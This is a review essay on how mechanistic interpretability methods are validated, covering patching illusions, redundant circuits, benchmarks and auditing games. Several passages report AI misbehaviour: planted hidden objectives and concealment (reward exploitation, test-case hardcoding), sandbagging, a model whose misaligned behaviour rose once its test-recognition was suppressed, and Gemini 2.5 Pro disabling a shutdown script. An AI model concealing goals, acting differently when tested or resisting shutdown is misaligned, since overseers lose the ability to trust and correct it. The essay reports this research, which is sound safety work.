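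Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched the neurons for a direction that carried the signal, and found one. They measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means that the preference is gone on average. Patching along the new direction scored 46.7%. Patching all the neurons scored −8%, which means it slightly strengthened the preference, though it would be expected to weaken it if the neurons carried the signal. This discrepancy arises because the layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the score dropped to 13.5%. Most of the patch's effect had depended on a component that, like $a$, cannot affect the output by itself.

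They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every part of a transformer adds its output. Patching along the direction they found there scored 140.7%, and still scored 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the name-copying heads cannot read. The direction was also close to the one those heads are most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in bottlenecks like the residual stream, which signals can't bypass, and never relying on a change in the output alone.

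The same mechanism helps explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that researchers could overwrite a fact in a language model by editing a layer that did not appear to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, such edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route, so its success does not show where the fact was stored.

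### Is it an illusion?

Several developers of distributed alignment search objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that these effects simply reflect how networks spread information across many neurons, and that the test for illusions rejects good explanations.

Wu and colleagues use a toy network built by Makelov and colleagues. It takes a number $x$, computes three activations $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The third activation is the obvious route from input to output. Wu and colleagues take its direction, remove the component that cannot affect the output, and patch along what remains. With a target input of 1 and a source input of 5, the full patch makes the network output 5, but the reduced patch gives only 1.8. The effect shrinks by 80%, so the obvious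 route looks like an illusion.

The 80% loss arises because the reduced direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is much shorter than 1, and a patch's effect shrinks with the square of the direction's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and at that length the reduced patch outputs the full 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss worse, but it removes the loss. The test still fails, because the *illusory* direction, reduced and rescaled in the same way, ends up on the same line and also outputs 5. Only one direction in this tiny network affects the output, and the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones when they all reduce to that one. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating the axes turns the illusory direction into the genuine one.

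Patching the neurons flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, on a task where the model is right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues read that as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can mislead, because a patch that moves the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would score about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts often share one signal, so a part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't flip answers. The two groups barely disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the neurons and 70% in the residual stream.

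Wu and colleagues' argument is strongest for the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do no more than switch the model to the other answer.

Whether changing the network's internals proves an explanation right depends on what the researcher is claiming. Patching along the diagonal does change the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network. But "the network uses this direction to keep track of names" is a claim about ordinary runs, and in the two-dimensional example the patch produces a state that ordinary runs never reach.

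The stronger claim could still be true if the part contains two signals, along $a + b$ and $a - b$, which normally cancel, and the patch disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and admit that they have no definition of the true explanation that would settle the question. Their best evidence against it is that they could find such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Training can't have put cancelling signals into those random weights. They also expect to find a direction of this kind in almost any layer of neurons that lies between two communicating parts, and it would be surprising if all those layers were involved. The neurons of layer 8 may still play a role, but a successful patch there is very weak evidence that they do.

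### When other parts compensate

Patching can make an unused part look important, and deletion can also mislead, since an important part can look useless if another part compensates for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so might be expected to produce backups.

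Some of the compensation comes from heads that were already active rather than from spares. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that when researchers delete the three main heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 Small, two later heads account for 39% of the recovery. These two heads normally suppress the copied name, and they suppress it less when less of it has been copied. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate for the loss of single heads on ordinary training text, but the repair is partial and noisy. So deleting a part usually does some damage, but less than the part's normal contribution would suggest.

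Redundancy complicates the definitions of necessity and sufficiency. If either of two parts can trigger a behaviour on its own, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a researcher who deletes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Deleting both at once would reveal the mistake, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A model with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

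It also means that two quite different circuits can each perform the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a version of this for transformers that behave approximately linearly. If two sets of connections barely overlap but make matching contributions to the output, each gives a circuit that preserves the model's accuracy. The theorem assumes that this redundancy exists, so how common it is has to be measured separately.

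### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The researchers first looked for circuits by taking every possible subset of the network's parts and connections, deleting the rest, and checking whether what was left still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate (such as AND or OR) that fitted its activations and those feeding into it. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

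They then started from the other end, with an algorithm, and looked for places in the network where it might be running. XOR can be computed in many ways, and they tried two:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B);
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

Both algorithms fitted the network. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match one or the other to it with perfect interchange accuracy, so even the stricter causal test did not identify a single algorithm.

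The figure of 45,543 overstates the number of distinct theories of XOR, because two circuits count as different if one has a single extra connection, and two explanations count as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two algorithms above are distinct theories, and both got perfect scores.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew. Going from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithm and network from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which must perform many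 tasks, are less ambiguous than a network trained only on XOR.

It is only a hope, though. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the same behavior can still have more than one circuit in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

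### Could they all be true?

One reply is that several explanations can be true together because, as Williams and colleagues argue, mechanisms have several levels. Méloux and colleagues accept this in general but say it does not apply to their results, because they compared explanations of the same kind for the same behaviour, such as the two XOR algorithms, both made of logic gates.

The two algorithms can't both be right if they assign their intermediate results to the same two groups of neurons. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but give the first group the activations it would have on (1, 1). According to the first algorithm, that group now indicates that at least one input is 1, while the second group still indicates that they aren't both 1, so the output should be 1. According to the second algorithm, neither group indicates that one input is 1 while the other is 0, so the output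 should be 0.

Both algorithms can pass the test if they are assigned to different neurons or read the activations differently. Either the network contains two working mechanisms, and each explanation is true but incomplete, or at least one of the matches relies on states that the network doesn't normally enter. In both cases, the explanations are not describing the same mechanism at different levels of abstraction.

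The reply is more convincing for the findings in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where changing the inputs led the search to circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. The paper also cites work in which the same name-copying head received entirely different internal signals from one sentence template to another while keeping its general role. It may well be true in all these cases that the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one, but an explanation that names the particular connections involved is true of only one circuit among many. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that mechanistic interpretability works at the wrong level, because it treats low-level components as the variables of a high-level explanation.

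Accepting the levels reply therefore means keeping the abstract claim but giving up the specific one. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand the model's strategy, but not for someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour by deleting the circuit behind it, because another circuit may still produce the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that different explanations of a network may be like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Physicists accept both. The comparison works only for explanations that agree on every intervention, including those nobody has tried, and a perfect score shows agreement only on the interventions tested.

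### Mappings that can fit anything

To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping that specifies which activations correspond to which of the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search allows only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the axes of activation space, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task.

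The proof relies on five assumptions, of which two do most of the work. One is that no layer loses any information about the input. A flexible enough mapping can then work out the whole input from the activations and run the algorithm itself. The other is that every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output, so the mapping can write back whatever setting gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The algorithm is then running in the mapping, whatever the network may be doing. (The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be counted, that the network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order, and that it solves the task.)

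A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used the Mary and John task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm they tested works out the order of the names, then picks one. With a non-linear mapping, it perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex mapping scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. These experiments go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

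The choice of mapping can also change where a computation seems to happen. One small network was trained to judge whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear mappings, the intermediate results seemed to have largely faded by the third layer, but with non-linear mappings they were as easy to find there as in the first.

This has limits. Sutter and colleagues could not match the small network to an algorithm that begins by copying its first input, and they think their mapping wasn't powerful enough. More importantly, their mappings for the Mary-and-John task scored low on names that had not appeared in training, apparently because they were fitted to particular names rather than to a general procedure. An obvious safeguard is to require that a mapping work on new kinds of input and fail on a random network.

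Researchers who allow any mapping will find whatever they look for. Restricting mappings to linear ones avoids this problem. In the Pythia models, the scores of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's own ability, as a real measurement should. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found features stored in other ways, which linear mappings may miss. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a mapping should be, and researchers never settled the same question about probes.

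### Testing published circuits

If a circuit is supposed to be the part of a model that carries out a task, it should have certain properties that researchers can test. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit alone and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
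- Independence: with the circuit removed, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should usually matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had built by hand to run a known program. The other four came from trained models: the circuit for Mary and John, one that continues repeated text (completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"), one that fills in variable names in code documentation, and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

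| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated text | fail | pass | pass |
| Code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 Small, and the other two trained circuits came from toy transformers. Removing about half the connections in the later-year circuit left it just as faithful to the model, as did removing about 20% of those in the Mary-and-John circuit.

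But these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though the researchers who found them misjudged which parts of the model belonged in them. Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random one of the same size from the rest of the model.

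The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model but ignores the margin, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails. A circuit passes a strict test whenever the test finds no significant evidence against it, which can also happen because the test is weak. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens with the equivalence or independence tests.

When the researchers replaced activations with values from a similar sentence, removing the entire model did less damage than removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero. This should worry anyone who relies on removing circuits, because how important a circuit looks can depend on what the researcher puts in its place.

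### The assumptions that papers leave out

Each of these failures breaks an assumption that researchers need in order to get from an experimental result to a mechanism. The diagonal direction, for example, violates the assumption that patching does not wake a dormant route. The audit that Lin and Liu published in May 2026 lists further assumptions for other methods:

- For probing combined with deletion, that the information is concentrated in one place and that the deletion removes all of it. Redundancy violates this.
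- For causal abstraction, that the search finds a real correspondence and not one that the search itself created. The non-linear mappings of Sutter and colleagues violate this.
- For sparse autoencoders, that the dictionary entries are the network's own units and not one of many ways to carve up its activations. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

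Of the ten papers in the main audit, six partly discussed their assumptions and four did not state them at all. Because the papers were hand-picked and only one person classified them, these figures don't show how common such omissions are across the field.

In the follow-up, two coders read the abstracts of thirty papers. They judged that between 19 and 26 treated a good validation score as if it established a mechanism, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu think this low figure strengthens their case, because it suggests that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. A simpler explanation is that people can't reliably judge a paper's assumptions from its abstract.

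Under the stricter way of counting in the follow-up, only two of seven papers on activation patching treated a validation score as proof of a mechanism, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction. Lin and Liu credit the published work on patching's failures with making people more careful, but with so few papers in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

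They want authors to number their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if it were false. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the list would have included the assumption that patching does not activate a parallel route. Reviewers could then have asked Wang and colleagues to test it before publication.

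## Do the methods work when the answer is known or the result must be useful?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers kept avoiding tests their methods could fail. He said they based their arguments on hand-picked neurons and circuits, without correcting for the many others they could have picked. They also studied tasks so easy that a person could guess the mechanism in advance, and seldom explained why they had chosen those tasks. Casper found some of this work convincing, including the studies of curve detection and modular addition. But people use neural networks for problems they can't solve by writing a program, and a method that needs a human to guess the program may not help there. Casper wanted benchmarks that compare interpretability tools on tasks engineers need done.

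Hand-picked examples mislead less when readers know how many attempts failed. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a success rate for their attribution graphs, diagrams tracing the features inside a model that led to a particular answer. The graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they judged by eye what counted as satisfying.

To avoid judging explanations by eye, researchers can test a method on a network whose mechanism they know because they built it in. They can also apply the method to a practical task and see whether it beats simpler tools.

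### Networks with a known mechanism

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Anyone who reads the program knows what the network computes and which parts compute it, so researchers can check the results of a circuit-finding method against a known answer.

Compiled networks look odd, however. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms, as follows:

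1. Assign each step of the algorithm to particular parts of the transformer.
2. Run the algorithm and the transformer on two inputs. Copy the value of one step from the second run into the first, do the same with the matching parts of the transformer, and penalise the transformer if its output differs from the algorithm's.
3. Swap the activations of parts that have no step assigned to them, and penalise any change in the output.

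An earlier version of this training lacked step 3. A network could then pass every test of its assigned parts while other parts still affected the answer, leaving the "known" circuit incomplete.

The new networks have weights much more like those of ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues also ran a circuit-finding method on the networks, removed the parts left out of the circuit, and measured how accuracy changed. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the changes in the new networks were closer to those in ordinary networks than the changes in the compiled networks were.

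They still differ from natural networks in the ways that make interpretation hardest. Each performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Step 3 also trains away the backups and parallel routes that McGrath and colleagues, among others, found in language models. These networks are therefore an easier test than natural ones, so failure on them counts against a method, but success doesn't show that it would work on a natural network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives a similar warning about compiled networks. The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues used to test sparse autoencoders do contain thousands of overlapping features, but no network computes with them.

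*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes both networks with known circuits and natural networks. One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. It includes a small transformer trained to solve the Mary-and-John task with a known circuit. A method's score on this transformer is the chance that it ranks a random real connection above a random irrelevant one, so guessing scores about 0.5.

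Nobody knows the true circuits of natural models, so there Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness instead:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $N$ is the whole network, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the network with every part ablated. If $f(C)$ is 1, $m$ is the same for the circuit as for the whole network. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so a perfect score is 0.

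| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Mary and John in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Refined approximation, using activations from another input | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The refined approximation does well in both columns, and Mueller and colleagues reasonably take results like this as a sign of progress. The results in the second row, from patching each connection in turn, are stranger. This method measures exactly the effects that the fast methods only estimate. It produced a circuit that closely matched GPT-2's behaviour, but in the known network it ranked real connections below irrelevant ones more often than not. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of changing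 single connections may not predict what happens when several change together.

The columns come from different networks, and only one network has a known circuit, so the table doesn't prove that wrong circuits get high faithfulness scores. But a researcher who saw only the second column would have trusted exact patching completely.

The other half of the benchmark concerns variables inside an algorithm. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If researchers find where the model stores the carry and replace it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1, distributed alignment search got the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer, more than any other method. This result is hard to interpret because the search may have partly missed the carry, or the model may add in some other way.

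Sparse autoencoders did no better here than plain neurons. For example, Mueller and colleagues looked for where Gemma 2 stores the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, distributed alignment search succeeded 76% of the time, selected neurons 63% and selected autoencoder features 54%. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains its directions on the variable it has to find. The comparison between neurons and features is fairer because the same procedure selected both. Dormant routes of the kind Makelov and colleagues found can still make the test's results misleading.

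*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the benchmark, in which four teams entered ten methods. Some improved circuit scores by combining existing methods, or by discarding connections whose effect was positive on some samples and negative on others. One team got better at locating variables, partly by using non-linear mappings. Some of this gain may come from the flexibility of such mappings, which Sutter and colleagues had shown to be a problem. However, competitors were scored on unseen examples, which limits how far a mapping can succeed by memorising.

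### Models with a planted secret

An auditing game is closer to what safety researchers need, which is to find something wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of investigators discovered it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But the game also produced techniques that need no access to the model's internals, such as making the model write the user's side of the conversation. One game with four teams cannot show which tools were responsible for the result.

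In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the exercise as often as researchers like. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. In each pair, both models learned to imitate evasive answers when asked about the behaviour, and one was also penalised for confessing.

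The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's responses, without examining the target's internals. Success rose to 58.0% with a tool that had the target continue raw text without chat formatting, 53.2% with one that made it write as the user, and 51.6% with one that forced the opening words of its reply.

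The tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned from documents and only imitated evasive answers, but lowered it by three or four percentage points among models that had been penalized for confessing. Steering the target model along an honesty direction did worst of all, with a success rate of 22.3% across all the models. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

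Sparse autoencoders added little overall, but they clearly helped with one model, which was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent succeeded in 1 run of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes, and two of them didn't use the model's internals.

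Sometimes the agent missed evidence that the tools had provided. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The poor score is therefore partly due to the agent, and a stronger one might get more out of the same tools. But an auditor choosing a tool today still needs to know how much it helps in practice.

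Planted behaviours also may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A bad tendency that emerged gradually throughout training could be more diffuse and harder to find. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest, where nine of twelve tools did worse than chat alone. If such a small change in training can remove a tool's advantage, these results are weak evidence of how well the tools would work on models without planted behaviours.

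Black-box tools don't always perform better. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests.

### Losing to a prompt

If a sparse autoencoder finds the direction for "baseball", adding that direction to a model's activations should make the model talk about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of steering with asking the model to mention the concept. The team included several developers of distributed alignment search. For each of four layers in two Gemma models, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features. They tested each method on two tasks.

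In the detection task, the method must distinguish text that contains the concept from text that does not, including text that uses a related word in another sense. In the steering task, the model answers an ordinary request while the method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the request and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept gets 0.

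| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations for text with the concept, subtracts the average for text without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It beat the autoencoder on both tasks. Counting words also beat the autoencoder on detection, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary alone.

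Probes detected concepts almost perfectly but were worse than autoencoders at steering the model's output. These results quantify the gap between detecting a concept and changing what the model writes.

The autoencoder's low detection score may be due more to its labels than to its features. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatically generated labels, which are often shallow or wrong. When they used labelled examples to pick a better feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The steering score, however, fell slightly to 0.157.

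Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels can improve steering too. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts by topic. If a feature was active in posts tagged "baseball" but not in others, they labelled it "baseball". They then kept the 50 best matches for each website and layer, chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and ran the same test. On several websites' topics, the autoencoder came close to the LoRA score from the original study, though it still scored below prompting.

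This is a partial correction. Wu and colleagues started from a concept and asked whether the autoencoder could steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen started from features that already matched a topic well, after discarding those that seemed unlikely to affect the output, so their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a user could find one for any given concept. The new topics were also simpler. Prompting also did better on them than on the old concepts, and the LoRA score came from the old concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that the autoencoder scored nearly as well as prompting on including the concept, which easier topics alone wouldn't explain.

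They accept that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow prompts, and they call steering "controlled damage". They see steering's value in research, where success could confirm that a feature's label is right. Successful steering is better evidence for a label than a list of the sentences that activate the feature most, but it doesn't confirm the label, because a direction that steers well may be only what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle.

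### DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features active, and later decided that using this measure had been a mistake. Nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable, or what reducing it would make possible.

The team learned more from practical tasks, such as detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few interpretable autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary probe, since it would have less opportunity to pick up quirks of the training examples. It mostly did not. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. In 2025 the team reduced its work on autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*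 still calls them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it advises researchers who already know what they want to study to collect labelled examples and use a simpler method.

The essay also announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and try the simplest methods first. It would measure progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He was also one of the three researchers who had shown how patching can mislead.

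The main example came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with that recognition and subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simple direction.

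Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning, without examining its internals. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when users had asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers found from its reasoning that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to let itself be shut down. When they made it clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They tested their explanation by changing the suspected cause and got the result they predicted, which many circuit papers don't achieve.

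*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the essay, argues that requiring researchers to beat black-box baselines selects for work that beats them, whether or not it produces any understanding. One commenter on the essay pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. The DeepMind team concedes that some of the field should keep doing undirected research, but thinks too many people already prefer it.

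A useful result doesn't establish that the explanation behind it is true. Subtracting the direction from Sonnet 4.5 was useful because it revealed behaviour that the tests had missed. But to conclude that the direction *represents* the recognition of tests, one would also have to rule out that any change of that size disrupts the model in the same way. Conversely, an accurate account of how GPT-2 picks "Mary" over "John" has no obvious use.

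Results on a proxy task can mislead. In the essay's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the honesty direction made the opposite error, producing confessions to things the models had never done. Tests of a detector therefore need to include kinds of lies it was not trained on, and honest answers that look suspicious.

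The pragmatic approach can still test whether an explanation is true. A proxy task can test a prediction that follows from the explanation and could fail, which is what Leavitt and Morcos asked for in 2020. The approach is weak if researchers choose only tasks on which a false explanation would work just as well.

### Testing the J-space

Anthropic's July 2026 work on the "J-space" combines a large claim about how models think with several tests of that kind. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that a model keeps a small set of concepts ready to talk about and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside that set. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether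 models have experiences.

To find these concepts, they measure how a small change at one layer affects the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ when the model processes word $t$, and $t'$ is the same word or a later one. The average is over 1,000 prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's table for turning final activations into words gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "soccer" now or later. This applies the idea behind Kim and colleagues' score $S(x)$ to every word at once. The J-space is the set of all points that can be reached by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

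In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The "soccer" direction was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the activation along that direction with the activation along the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

They then tested whether the J-space has a special role or whether any representation of rugby would work as well. For each concept, they recorded the activations after "Tell me about" followed by its name, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and scaled both to the same size. The J-space part held only 6 or 7% of the variation, but swapping one concept's J-space part for another's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.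 The smaller effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

The equal scaling is a good control because it rules out the explanation that one part had more effect only because it was changed more. But Gurnee and colleagues selected their directions for their effect on the model's output, so we should expect those directions to affect it, and they acknowledge that some such relationship follows from the definition. The 59% against 5% is therefore weaker support for a "workspace" than it looks.

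Other tests are less circular. In one, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the J-space halfway through the word "crookedly", although the model wrote only the sentence. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, and then "seven" at a later layer. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared. Telling the model to *ignore* a concept sometimes made it appear, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, a result that the definition of the J-space doesn't guarantee.

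They also looked at models with planted misbehaviour, as in an auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward system, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one disposed to write malicious code. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had planted, whereas an auditor would have to pick the telling word out of thousands.

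The riskiest prediction was that training a model to say different things would also change how it behaves when nobody asks it to speak. This should follow if the model reasons with concepts that it is ready to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. Training on ethical statements might improve behaviour for many reasons, but the reversal is much harder to explain if the J-space is only a record of what the model might say.

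Anthropic also sought outside criticism before publication. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with one of its researchers while the work was still changing. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they find several close similarities to the human workspace, discuss where the parallel breaks down, and propose further tests.

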